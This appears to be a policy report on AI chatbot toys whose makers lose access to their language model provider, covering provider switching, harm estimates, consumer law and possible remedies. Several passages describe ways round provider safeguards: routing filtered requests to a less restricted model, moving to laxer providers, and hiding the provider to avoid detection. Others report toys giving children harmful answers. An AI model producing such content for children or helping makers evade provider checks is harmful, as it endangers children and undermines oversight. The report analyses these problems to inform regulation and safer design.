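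Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes a compromise that OpenAI and Latitude agreed on in August 2021. If a player's words triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send them to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking them. That model was slower and ran under Latitude's rules. A toy maker could do the same with two providers, sending the stricter one only the conversations it would accept.

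Latitude then moved to AI21 Labs, another company that sells access to language models. AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) gives two main reasons. OpenAI's restrictions on violence made it hard to write about quests and sword fights, and running the game at scale was expensive. AI21 eventually replaced a model that had 178 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with a 17-billion-parameter one that cost less and answered faster. Both reasons are plausible, although AI21 was advertising its own service. Price would matter at least as much to the maker of a $99 toy.

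Latitude looked for a provider with fewer restrictions and found one, but it kept the prohibition that had started the dispute, on sexual content involving minors. AI Dungeon's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* describes a Mature level for adults that does not limit violent or other mature content, and a filter for sexual content involving minors that players can still trigger at that level. Latitude also later returned to OpenAI's technology. According to AI Dungeon's *Product Updates*, it changed the default for new subscribers at some point from an AI21 model to ChatGPT.

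Latitude's case only partly supports the fear that makers move to careless providers. The company dropped the rules it thought excessive for adults and kept the one it agreed with. A toy maker might do the same, or it might agree with none of its provider's rules. Nobody appears to have counted harmful scenes before and after Latitude moved, so it is unclear whether the game became safer overall.

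### OpenAI's 2024 block on China

OpenAI caused a much larger move in the summer of 2024. China had never been on its list of supported countries, but developers there had found ways to use its models. In June OpenAI warned them that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported places on 9 July, about two weeks later. Within days Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and other Chinese providers offered free usage and help with switching. Microsoft said that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Azure.

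Rival model providers compete for makers that have been cut off, because those makers' business is worth money. This helps owners, whose devices are more likely to keep working, but it also means that a maker can expect offers even after a suspension.

The block is weak evidence on whether careless makers seek out careless providers, because it applied by location, and a developer with excellent filters had to move along with one that had none. There seems to be no study of whether the products of developers that moved became more or less safe. Chinese providers also work under their own government's content rules, which are strict on some subjects, so moving to one doesn't mean escaping supervision.

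It is also unclear how complete the block was. More than a year later, Alilo, based in Shenzhen, was advertising that its toy rabbit used an OpenAI model. If so, the toy's requests must have reached OpenAI through a server abroad or another company. Alilo may also have made the claim falsely to help sell the toy.

### Whether the next model is less safe

A provider may be careful in writing its rules, checking its customers or training its model without being careful in all three. Google's ban on products for children is stricter than OpenAI's policy, yet toy makers advertise that their products use Gemini. Anthropic asks developers about use by minors and then permits the product on conditions. OpenAI forbids customers to endanger children, but its GPT-4o model produced Kumma's worst conversations.

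Murray and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison when they tried the Kumma bear on both GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The bear gave alarming answers on both, and the results don't rank the two models.

Other tests compare whole toys. Common Sense Media (2026) found that 27% of AI toys' outputs were unsuitable for children, including some involving self-harm, even though every toy it tested had guardrails. Daily Voice reports that in PIRG's 2026 tests, the $120 GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. These answers reflected the maker's instructions and filters as well as the model, and the public often doesn't know which model a toy used.

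So there is no good reason to assume that a Chinese or open-weight model would make a toy more dangerous. One disadvantage of an open-weight model is that its developer can't correct copies that makers are already running. But the model changes only when the maker changes it, so a maker that has tested it through hundreds of long conversations knows what it is selling, whereas a provider may update or retire a rented model.

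To settle the matter, testers would need to put the same questions to several models inside the same toy, with the same filters, and continue each conversation long enough for safeguards to begin to weaken. Short tests could give a false ranking, because both Alilo's rabbit and the GoLabs panda became less reliable as conversations went on.

### When displacement cancels the benefit

Whether a cutoff reduces harm depends on how many toys move to a substitute model and how that model behaves. Suppose each toy averages h0 harmful exchanges per month before the cutoff, and a share d of the toys continue on a substitute, where they average h1. The other toys stop talking and cause no more harmful exchanges. For N toys, the monthly total changes from N × h0 to N × d × h1, so harm falls only if d × h1 is below h0.

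In an invented example, 10,000 toys average 0.5 harmful exchanges each per month before the cutoff (h0 = 0.5), for a total of 5,000 a month. After the cutoff, 8,000 toys still talk (d = 0.8) and 2,000 are silent.

| Rate on the substitute (h1) | Change from the 2,000 silent toys | Change from the 8,000 that continue | New monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,000 fewer | 800 fewer | 3,200 |
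| 0.5 | 1,000 fewer | None | 4,000 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 fewer | 1,600 more | 5,600 |

The break-even rate is h0 divided by d, here 0.625. The substitute can be up to a quarter worse than the original before total harm rises, because toys that have stopped working no longer add to it. The middle row shows roughly what would happen if makers opened new accounts with the same provider and fixed nothing. Harm would fall by a fifth, but only because a fifth of the toys had stopped working.

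For a single maker, d is probably close to 0 or 1, since all its toys normally share a server. 0.8 makes more sense as an average across makers, for example if two of ten makers with 1,000 toys each never found another model. When a maker moves its whole range, as FoloToy seems to have done, there are almost no silent toys to offset a worse substitute. The cutoff then reduces harm in the long run only if h1 is lower than h0.

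A cutoff can look better than it is if its effects are measured too soon. Silencing all 10,000 toys for ten days would prevent about 1,670 harmful exchanges. With a substitute rate of 0.7, the 600 extra exchanges a month would cancel out that reduction in under three months. A researcher who stopped counting after six weeks would still find a net reduction and report that the cutoff had worked.

The right starting figure is also hard to choose, because it should be the rate the toys would have had without a cutoff, which may be lower than the rate before it. Suppose bad publicity alone would have pushed the maker to fix its filters and reduce the rate to 0.3. The toys would then have produced 3,000 harmful exchanges a month without a cutoff, fewer than the 3,200 in the most favourable row of the table. The rate FoloToy's toys would have had without a cutoff is unknown.

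None of these rates comes from measurements of real households. The 27% that Common Sense Media found is a share of outputs in a test, so it doesn't show how many such outputs occur in a month of ordinary play. Testers may also raise sensitive subjects more often than a child would. The conversations that pass through the makers' servers could supply real figures, but someone would have to read what children say in their bedrooms.

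A single total also counts every exchange equally. A toy that mentions where a family keeps its plastic bags is less worrying than one that describes sexual practices to a six-year-old. If a replacement model makes the first kind of answer more common and the second much rarer, h1 could exceed h0 even though children are better off.

### Adding what owners lose

In the most favourable row, the cutoff prevents 1,800 harmful exchanges a month and leaves 2,000 owners with silent toys. If each toy cost $99, as Kumma did, those owners paid $198,000 in total, or about $9 for each exchange prevented over a year. Most parents would probably accept that price to prevent a sexually explicit conversation, but might not to prevent a remark about plastic bags.

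However, the toy's price is a poor measure of the loss. An owner loses almost nothing when a toy that has spent six months in a cupboard stops talking, but disabling that toy also prevents no harm, because it was causing none. The toys that children use every day account for most of the danger and most of the attachment, and a cutoff affects both. The owners of the other 8,000 toys may also lose something if the character they knew comes back with a different manner.

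Measuring all this would require knowing how many toys were in regular use when the model became unavailable, how long they stayed silent, and what happened in the households afterwards. The maker may have the first two figures but has little reason to publish them. To learn what happened in the households, researchers would have to find families within days of a cut-off that perhaps neither the provider nor the maker announced.

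In the bottom row of the table, total harm rises even though 2,000 owners lose their toys. Their loss brings no direct benefit, so only the cutoff's effect on other makers could justify it.

### Deterrence

A suspension might persuade makers that have never been suspended to test their toys more carefully, and even a small improvement could offset the 600 extra harmful exchanges in the worst row of the example. If other makers have 100,000 toys between them, each with 0.5 harmful exchanges a month, the total is 50,000 a month, and a 1.2% drop would mean 600 fewer.

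For the same reason, deterrence could have a real effect that goes unnoticed. PIRG tested seven chatbot toys in 2026, too few to detect an improvement of 1.2%. It had also tested a different set of toys the year before, so the number that failed each year doesn't show a trend.

The evidence is mixed on whether the suspension changed other makers' behavior. Four months after OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the makers of more than 20 toys still claimed to use OpenAI's systems. OpenAI allows such toys, and some of the makers may have improved their filters after reading about Kumma, so this doesn't show that the suspension failed. The five toys whose makers claimed to use Google's models are stronger evidence of weak deterrence, because Google plainly forbids this use. Whether or not the claims were true, the makers apparently expected no consequences. Alilo's rabbit also failed a second time, even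 though the company could have learned from FoloToy's experience and its own bad publicity.

The threat of a cut-off deters makers only if they think the provider will catch them and that being caught will be expensive. The sign-up test and the search for Alilo suggest that the provider is unlikely to catch a maker unless a consumer group publishes its findings first. The expense depends heavily on how easily the maker can switch to another provider. Other makers could see how quickly Kumma returned to sale.

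When makers can switch models more easily, fewer owners end up with silent toys, but makers also have less to fear from a suspension. A provider could strengthen the threat by making it harder for makers to find substitutes, but much of the added harm would fall on families whose toys stop working.

Fear of a cutoff could also lead a maker to stop naming its provider, buy through a reseller or avoid companies that monitor their customers closely, instead of improving its filter. Outsiders would then see fewer suspensions and might conclude that toys had become safer. Providers publish no regular list of the toy makers they cut off, so outsiders can't tell whether a maker has been deterred from selling unsafe toys or is avoiding detection.

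Makers also face other growing pressures. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, reported on 3 December that Amazon had begun removing AI toys and was introducing strict checks on future ones. For a company that depends on Amazon for its Christmas sales, this may be a greater threat than losing one of several possible models. If PIRG finds safer toys in 2027, it will therefore be very hard to tell how much OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy two years earlier contributed.

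## What owners can claim from the seller, the maker or the provider

Suppose a family buys a $99 talking bear from a shop in April 2026. In December the provider cuts off the maker because the bear has been giving children dangerous advice. The maker stays in business but doesn't find another model, so the bear stops talking and the family wants its money back.

The family could try to claim from the shop, the maker or the provider, but it has no contract with the provider. No court appears to have ruled on a case like this, so the family would have to rely on general consumer law, which differs a lot between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

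### Recalls in the United States

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, oversees toy recalls. Under section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, it can order a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to repair a hazardous product, replace it or refund the price. It must offer a hearing first, and most companies agree to a recall without an order. When the CPSC does order a refund, the company can deduct an allowance for use only if the owner has had the product for at least a year. After eight months, this family would get the full $99.

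A cutoff triggers none of these remedies, because the provider is only enforcing its contract with the maker.

However, a maker that learns of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury must normally report it to the CPSC within 24 hours. If the provider explained why it was suspending the maker, that explanation could start the 24-hour period.

Whether the bear qualifies for a recall depends on what it said, because the Act covers death, injury and illness. A bear that tells a five-year-old how to light a match could plausibly cause a burn. A sexually explicit conversation is harder to fit into the Act, even though many parents would find it more disturbing.

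The cutoff could make a recall less likely, because a bear that no longer talks can't give dangerous advice. If the maker later restored the bear with better filters, the CPSC might accept that as a repair. The family would then have a working toy but no refund. Kumma's owners probably ended up in the same position, though without a recall.

A recall can help when the seller is hard to find. The child-safety coalition that wrote to Amazon in November 2026 noted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, most of them from little-known outside vendors (Verghese, 2026, *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, a press release from the children's advocacy group Fairplay). A family may never get an answer from such a vendor. In 2024 the CPSC decided that Amazon was legally a distributor of goods it stored and shipped for outside sellers, so it had to handle recalls of those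 goods. Amazon challenged the decision in court.

### Implied warranty

Almost every US state has adopted a version of the Uniform Commercial Code, which requires a merchant's goods to be fit for their ordinary purpose. Buyers get this *implied warranty* without any written promise, and they generally have four years from delivery to sue.

The family would have difficulty claiming under the warranty because it concerns the bear's condition on delivery, and the bear talked for eight months. The shop can argue that it sold a working toy in April and that another company's decision in December didn't make it defective.

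The family could reply that the bear was never fit for a child, because the weak safeguards that led to the cutoff were there from the start. To prove this, the family would need to know what the provider found. Providers rarely publish that, so a consumer group's test of the same toy might be the best evidence available.

This reply works only if the provider cut off the maker for safety reasons. If the provider had acted because a rival was buying the maker, as Anthropic did with Windsurf, the family would have to argue that the device was defective because it relied on one model that another company could withdraw. A court might accept that, but the shop could point out that many similar devices depend on a provider in the same way.

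In many states, a shop can exclude the implied warranty by selling goods "as is". But under the federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a company that gives a written warranty cannot exclude the implied one altogether. If the written warranty is limited, the company can usually restrict the implied warranty to the same period, provided the period is reasonable.

A short written warranty can leave a family worse off than no written warranty. In California, the implied warranty on consumer goods lasts as long as the written one, but at least 60 days and at most a year. If the bear came with a 90-day warranty, both warranties would have expired in July. If it came with no written warranty and the shop had not excluded the implied one, the family would be protected until the following April.

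Suing the maker instead of the shop may not work, because some states allow implied warranty claims only against the company that sold the buyer the device, at least when the loss is purely financial. The maker's terms may add obstacles. For example, Singapore law governs FoloToy's terms. For a $99 claim, small claims court is the realistic option, unless enough owners join a class action to interest a lawyer.

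### The FTC's letter about Revolv

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, even if no customer has sued. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss per person can count as substantial harm if enough people suffer it.

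The FTC applied this test to the Revolv home hub, which Nest shut down in 2016. Engle (2016) confirmed in a letter to Nest that July (*Nest Labs, Inc., FTC File No. 162-3119*) that FTC staff had investigated whether the shutdown violated Section 5. Nest had told owners that the hub would stop working on 15 May, but the letter gives the date as 19 June.

FTC staff were concerned that owners would not expect a company to make their hubs unusable. They closed the case without recommending action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and had given refunds. Nest had at first offered only to consider complaints case by case, according to perzanow.ski's legal commentary *FTC's Revolv investigation* (2016). The commentary suggests that the investigation may have helped change Nest's mind.

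The letter is encouraging for owners, but it is not a ruling and does not bind later companies. Revolv's owners also had two advantages over the family with the bear. Their hub came with a "lifetime subscription", an explicit promise about the future, and they wanted a refund from the same company that had shut it down, whereas a toy maker would blame its provider.

The maker shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility just by blaming the provider. The FTC would have trouble calling the provider's decision unfair, because withdrawing a model from a dangerous toy protects children. Keeping the family's $99 doesn't. The FTC could also ask whether the maker had warned buyers that the bear would stop talking if the maker lost its provider.

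Even if the FTC took the case, the family might not get any money. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its quickest method of getting court-ordered refunds, though it can still seek refunds by slower methods. Individuals can't sue under Section 5, but most states have their own laws against unfair or deceptive practices, and many of these let consumers sue.

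### How few makers disclose a support period

Buyers who want to avoid this problem have little information to help them choose a device. In November 2024 the FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* described a staff survey of 184 connected products, including phones, home appliances and health monitors. For nearly 89% of them, the manufacturer's web page didn't disclose how long software updates would last.

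FTC staff concluded that failing to disclose how long a smart device will be supported could, depending on the facts, violate the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act or Section 5 of the FTC Act, according to Mondaq's *FTC report on product support for smart devices suggests future enforcement push*. The report was a warning and created no new rule.

The survey asked about updates, not about the service that lets a bear talk. A maker could honestly promise five years of updates and lose access to its language model in the eighth month. To warn buyers properly, it would also have to disclose how long it expected the bear to keep talking and what would happen if its provider withdrew.

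States have begun to consider disclosure laws. In 2025 Consumer Reports and other groups drafted a model bill that would require makers of connected products to disclose a minimum support period and notify owners before it ended. Massachusetts legislators have proposed similar requirements. Such a law would help buyers compare products, but it would not by itself entitle them to a refund when a product stopped working. It would make it easier to sue a maker that ended support earlier than it had promised.

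### The seller's liability in the European Union

The family would have a much better claim if it lived in the EU. Directive 2019/771 on the sale of goods covers "goods with digital elements", meaning products that need digital content or a digital service to perform their functions. A bear that talks only through a server fits this definition well.

The shop is responsible for the digital service as well as the bear, even if another company supplies the service. If it is unclear whether the sale included the service, the Directive presumes that it did. The shop remains responsible even if a parent accepted the maker's separate terms during setup.

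The timing problem that weakens the American claim largely disappears. For most faults, the shop is liable only if the fault existed on delivery. But if the sale includes a continuous digital service, the shop is also liable if that service fails within two years of delivery, or within the supply period promised in the contract if that is longer. The Directive's preamble gives live traffic data for a navigation system as an example of a continuous service. The bear's replies seem similar, since the bear needs a new one every time a child speaks.

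The family would not have to prove that the bear was unsafe in April or find out why it had stopped talking. The family would have the same claim if the provider had cut off the maker over a change of ownership. During the two years, the shop must prove that the service worked as it should.

The family usually has to give the shop a chance to repair or replace the bear, free of charge and within a reasonable time, before demanding a refund. Another bear of the same kind would be silent too, so the only useful remedy is to get the maker to connect a new model. If that doesn't happen, the family can ask for a price reduction, or end the contract and return the bear for a refund. National law determines whether the shop can deduct anything for the eight months of use.

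If the maker switched models within ten days, as FoloToy may have done, the shop would probably have repaired the bear in time. A child who disliked the bear's new manner would have a weak claim, unless the seller or maker had promised a particular character or model. For example, if an advertisement said the bear ran on GPT-4o, the family could argue that it no longer matched its description after the switch.

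These rules make the shop pay for a decision by a provider it may never have heard of. The Directive lets the shop try to recover its loss, under national law, from whichever company earlier in the supply chain was responsible, which after a safety breach would normally be the maker. A large retailer may be able to insist on reimbursement in its supply contracts, but a small toy shop could have to bear the loss itself.

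The right is also harder to enforce when the seller is outside the EU. A parent in Lyon who ordered the bear from an overseas website might have a good claim but no practical way to pursue it. If the family pays the maker for a separate subscription, a companion law, Directive 2019/770, covers that contract. The family can then claim from the maker for the months of service it didn't receive.

### Security support under the Cyber Resilience Act

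The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to fix security vulnerabilities, but it does not guarantee that the products will keep working. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to provide fixes throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, and tell buyers when the period ends. The Act lists internet-connected toys that can speak among the products that need stricter assessment.

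During the support period, the maker must fix vulnerabilities, such as a flaw that lets a stranger listen to a child through the bear's microphone. The Act also covers the security of remote servers that a product needs, but it doesn't require the maker to keep the conversation service running for five years. If the bear lost its language model and stopped speaking, the maker could still comply with the Act by sending security updates.

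The date could still help the family indirectly in a claim against the shop, because a buyer who sees "supported until 2032" on a box might reasonably expect the bear to talk until then. The shop would reply that the date referred to security.

EU recall rules are separate from both laws. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, the company responsible for a recall must normally offer at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement and refund. As in the United States, a provider's cutoff is not a recall, so it doesn't trigger these rules.

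### The United Kingdom

Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, the seller is responsible for goods that are faulty or unfit for their purpose. If a fault appears within six months, the law presumes that it was present on delivery. This bear worked for eight months, so the family would have to prove that the fault was present on delivery, as they would in the United States.

Section 39 of the same Act may offer a better route. It applies when a contract includes a facility that receives digital content from the consumer and sends digital content back. Unless the contract specifies a period, the facility must remain available for a reasonable time. A server that receives a child's recorded question and returns a spoken answer seems to fit, and eight months is short for a $99 toy.

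UK law also requires makers of connected products to publish a minimum period for security updates, but it doesn't set how long that period must be and doesn't cover the conversation service. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act lets British shoppers seek a refund from their credit card company when a seller won't give one, but only for items costing more than £100, so a single bear at this price wouldn't qualify.

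### Why the provider is hard to reach

The family has no contract with the provider, so it would need another kind of legal claim. The obvious one is negligence, but US courts generally don't award compensation for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract. The family could instead accuse the provider of interfering with the family's contract with the maker, but the provider would have a strong defence if it had used its own contractual right to stop supplying a dangerous toy.

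The position changes if the model's advice injures someone. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. An injured person can claim from the maker of a defective component, and a digital service that the product needs can count as a component. A parent whose child was burned after following the bear's instructions might therefore have a claim against the provider as well as the maker. The Directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, but it doesn't cover the loss of the defective product itself, so the family couldn't use it to get their money back.

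Owners who self-host have a contract with the provider, but only for access to a model. Any claim would probably concern the fees for that access, and the provider's limits on liability would apply.

In principle, the family could claim from the shop, the shop from the maker and the maker from the provider, each under its own contract. The maker's claim would usually fail, because providers exclude liability for suspensions, and in this case the maker had broken the rules.

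That is a reasonable result after a safety breach. The maker could have tested the bear properly, and a provider that had to refund every owner would be slower to cut off a dangerous product. The argument is weaker when the provider acts for commercial reasons, because the maker may have done nothing wrong and the provider gains from a decision that harms other people. Current contracts treat the two situations much the same.

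### The New York and California bans

Two US states have banned new sales of toys like the bear. Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, reported that Governor Hochul signed New York's five-year ban on 24 November 2026, too late for that year's Christmas shopping. The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on the ninetieth day after it becomes law, which is 22 February 2027, and applies to toys for children aged 12 or younger.

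California's ban covers a wider age range and lasts for less time. It starts in January 2027. It covers toys for children under 16 and expires on 1 January 2031, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026).

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| What the law bans | Making, exchanging, holding for sale, distributing or selling chatbot toys | Making, selling or exchanging them, having them with intent to sell or exchange, or offering them to retailers |
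| Toys already in homes | Families can keep them | Families can keep them |
| Online service for those toys | No requirement to continue or stop it | No requirement to continue or stop it under the ban; existing chatbot rules still apply |
| Refunds for earlier buyers | None | None |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation | People whom a violation injures can sue |

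Neither law helps the family, because the shop sold the bear lawfully in April 2026. New York's bill defines a "user" of a chatbot toy but gives users no rights, and any penalties would go to the state.

The bans may block some ways of recovering the money. Both cover sales by any "person", so a parent who sold a working bear second-hand could technically break the law. A parent in New York is unlikely to face action, because the attorney general can act only against an "operator", meaning someone who operates or provides the toy's AI companion. Both laws also forbid exchanging chatbot toys, which could stop a shop from replacing a faulty bear, so the shop would do better to offer a refund.

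Someone who buys a banned toy in California after the law takes effect could have a much stronger claim. The ban is in the same chapter of state law as California's existing rules on companion chatbots. A section of that chapter, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, lets a person injured by a violation recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable legal fees. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the toy ban, this section applies to the ban too.

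$1,000 is about ten times the price of a $99 bear. The buyer would still have to show that the illegal sale injured them, and a court might not count disappointment with a silent toy as an injury. Oddly, a family that buys the bear in December 2026 has only its warranty rights, while one that buys the same bear a month later may be able to claim $1,000.

Other laws could affect the service behind toys already in homes. In October 2026 New York enacted a law requiring companies to block "harmful features" in chatbots for users under 18, including pretending to be a friend, according to Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*. If the law's definitions cover toys, a maker might have to change how a bear it has already sold talks, or switch off its conversations in New York. The child would then lose the bear's familiar character, even though the ban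 on chatbot toys does not apply to that bear.

### Amazon's and eBay's removals

Amazon removed children's chatbot toys from sale in early December 2026, including products from Miko, Curio, Alilo, GoLabs and four other brands, according to Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026). Amazon said brands selling AI toys must get its approval in advance and meet additional safety and privacy requirements. AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale, and Fairplay said a few children's toys had "slipped through the cracks". Amazon also said it would not sell the toys in California once the state's ban took effect, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

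eBay followed on 4 December, as Verghese (2026), in *Breaking News*, another Fairplay press release, announced.

Removing a product from sale doesn't disconnect the toys that families already own or give those families a right to a refund. Amazon doesn't run the toys' servers or supply their language models, so a Miko robot bought in October should keep talking. The coalition had asked both companies to warn earlier buyers and offer them refunds, and to reply by Christmas. In its statement to PIRG, as Giella quotes it, Amazon discusses the brands it will allow to sell but doesn't mention warnings or refunds.

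A marketplace could offer refunds voluntarily, as Nest eventually did for Revolv. Amazon could afford to refund every chatbot toy, but it might hesitate because many had worked well and said nothing harmful, and because outside vendors had received most of the money. A refund limited to toys that had failed safety tests or stopped working would be easier to justify.

The removals and the state bans could also cause more toys to go silent. A maker that charges $99 once, with no subscription, pays for speech and language services every time a child uses a toy it has already sold, and it may rely on new sales to cover those bills. If it can no longer sell on Amazon or in two large states, it may close its servers even though no provider has cut it off. The family could still have a claim against the shop, but a claim against the maker might be worth nothing.

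## How to cut off a maker without abandoning the owners

A family whose bear stops talking may be able to claim against the shop, but the claim could take months and wouldn't help the child that evening. Providers, makers and sellers could do more for owners, mostly by preparing before a provider disables a maker's key.

### Checking toys before they go on sale

Fifty-two British MPs and peers want chatbot toys taken off sale until they are proven safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*). Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, prefers enforceable standards. He argues that a ban treats careful and careless companies alike, which removes a reason to invest in safety (Hinduja, 2026, *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*).

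A provider could test a toy when its maker applies for access, or a marketplace could test it before listing it. The test should involve children and include long conversations, in which Kumma and Alilo's rabbit did worst. Hinduja describes a University of Cambridge study of 14 young children playing with an AI toy. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, replied that it was a happy little bot and asked what to talk about next. An adult working through a list of forbidden subjects could easily miss that fault. The Cambridge team called for testing with children before release.

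Testing would take time and money, which would be hardest on small companies. A pass would also apply only to the model and filters the toy had when it was tested. If the maker later changed models, it would need to test again while the toy's owners waited.

A register of companies that make children's devices could also help, given OpenAI's difficulty in finding an account for Alilo. Each entry could list the maker's products, the accounts and resellers behind them, roughly how many devices are in use and whom to call. A provider could then see that thousands of toys depended on a key before disabling it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Most presumably belonged to individuals, but staff can't investigate what depends on each account at that rate.

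If providers shared the register, an unsafe maker would find it harder to move quietly to another provider. But a mistaken entry could shut an honest company out of the whole market, so makers would need a way to appeal. The register would also miss any maker that bought access through a reseller without disclosing it.

### What the label should say

Consumer Reports' *Model Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Act* (2025) would let a maker extend its promised support period but not shorten it. The maker would also have to list on its website the features owners lose when support ends.

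The promise covers technical support, security updates and bug fixes, but not conversation. A useful label for a talking device would therefore include a separate end date for conversation support, the model's name and a description of what the device can do without the model.

In an open letter of January 2026 (misdated 2025), Fairplay and dozens of other groups complained that toy makers weren't open enough about which models they used or how they had tested their toys. A model's name printed on the box would go out of date if the maker switched models, so the box could link to a page that the maker keeps current.

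California's SB 898 would have gone beyond disclosure by setting a minimum support period of five years, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 898 (Weber Pierson)* (2026). The bill stalled on 13 August when a committee held it, according to CalMatters' *SB 898* (2026).

Business groups had opposed the bill. CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, argued in a coalition letter that the bill covered products and subscription services with very different lifecycles, and that setting end-of-life plans years ahead would discourage experiments. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) preferred a voluntary label, the US Cyber Trust Mark.

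The objection about planning ahead has some force against a five-year minimum, since the maker of a $99 toy can't know what its provider will charge or allow in the fourth year. It is weaker against disclosure alone, because a company that can promise only 12 months of conversation could print that on the box and let parents decide whether the toy is worth the price. A bankrupt maker could still break that promise.

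### Fallbacks that don't bring the danger back

If a maker tested a second provider's model before launch, it could cut the outage from days to minutes. The maker would have to pay for a second round of tests and repeat them whenever either model changed. FoloToy's server lets engineers assign a different model to each character, so a maker could prepare replacements one character at a time.

The server could switch to this backup automatically if a provider retired a model or withdrew it over a change of ownership. After a safety suspension, the backup would stay off until an independent tester had passed the toy with its new model, so that the maker couldn't use it to escape the suspension.

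For this to work, the provider would have to tell the server why access had ended. A 401 error doesn't give the reason, but OpenAI already returns a distinct code, cyber_policy, when it limits access over suspicious cybersecurity activity, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. Providers could add a similar code for child safety. Since a dishonest maker could program its server to ignore the code, a marketplace or regulator would have to require this arrangement and check that makers follow it.

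Recorded stories and songs involve less risk. The maker can listen to every recording before selling the toy, and a recording won't drift into sexual content after twenty minutes. An hour of speech at 64 kilobits per second takes up about 29 megabytes, so ten hours would fit in less than 300 megabytes. The child can no longer ask it questions and may get bored, but still has a toy that does something.

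If a toy had some recordings and a switch for offline mode, a worried parent could also use the switch to stop the AI conversations without waiting for the provider to act. In questions that Fairplay attached to its letter, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked six toymakers whether parents can fully disable the cloud-connected AI functions.

### Money for refunds

Large companies can pay refunds from their own funds. When Spotify shut down Car Thing, its music player for cars, it offered owners full refunds, according to TechRadar's *Bose shows Sonos and Spotify how it's done* (2026). A small toy company may have already spent the money its customers paid.

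EU law requires organisers of package holidays to protect travellers' money in case they go bankrupt. Toy makers could similarly pay into a shared fund for refunds with every device they sell. A maker that had sold 10,000 toys at $99 would need $990,000 to refund everyone. If it saved $5 a toy by itself, it would have $50,000, enough to refund about 500 families.

A fund shared by many makers would cover much more. If 5% of all toys permanently lost the ability to converse during the period covered, a contribution of $4.95 per toy would pay for full refunds, before administrative costs. The 5% is only illustrative, and a register of makers could eventually provide a real figure. The fund would have to hold the money separately from the makers' accounts, or a bankrupt maker's creditors might claim it. Careful makers would also subsidise careless ones unless contributions depended on test results.

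### Warnings, limits and immediate stops

OpenAI already enforces some of its rules in stages. *Safety checks* says OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer repeatedly exceeds a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the customer loses access to the model. OpenAI may also delay a reply while it runs extra checks, which would cause a long pause on a toy.

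OpenAI can also block one of a customer's users instead of the whole customer if the customer sends a *safety identifier*, a code that represents the user without revealing a name. Under the cybersecurity rules, OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire customer that doesn't supply these codes. With them, it can limit only the affected user, after a human review and warnings. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask it to restore access early.

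OpenAI currently describes these individual blocks for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. They would be a poor fit for most toy safety problems, because they are meant for cases where the user is to blame. Blocking somebody who keeps asking a chatbot how to make a pathogen protects the public without affecting other users. When a toy bear brings up sex with a child, the child has done nothing wrong, and every bear on the same server probably has the same fault.

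With a code for each toy, the provider could also keep serving toys that were active before a certain date and refuse any that appeared later. Existing owners would lose nothing, but the maker couldn't sell more working toys. Google's compromise on Works with Nest was similar. However, a bear bought in November and first switched on at Christmas would count as new if the cutoff fell in between. A dishonest maker could also give new toys old codes, since the maker assigns them.

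A stricter mode would suit faults that are worrying but not urgent. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, then lift them after a period with few or no violations. A provider could do the same to a maker's whole account. Anthropic also says it may supply a child-safety system prompt to organisations serving minors. A provider could make such a prompt compulsory after a breach.

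Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests a narrower option, in which a developer limits users to set prompts or a fixed body of text. A toy bear in this mode might read approved stories and answer questions about them but decline to chat about anything else. The provider would have to test the mode in the toy itself, because a filter that works well on typed text can fail when the toy mishears a child. An overly strict filter could annoy families as much as AI Dungeon's filter annoyed its players.

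How much warning a provider should give depends on what the toys will do before the cutoff. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 toys, a seven-day warning would allow about 1,170 more harmful exchanges. That might be acceptable if the toys were pressing children to keep playing, but not if they were describing sexual practices.

| Breach | First response | What owners keep | Next step if the maker doesn't fix it |
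|---|---|---|---|
| A missing test report | Warning with a deadline | Everything | Block new devices |
| Purchase by a company the provider distrusts | Several months' notice and a block on new devices | Existing devices work during the notice period | End access |
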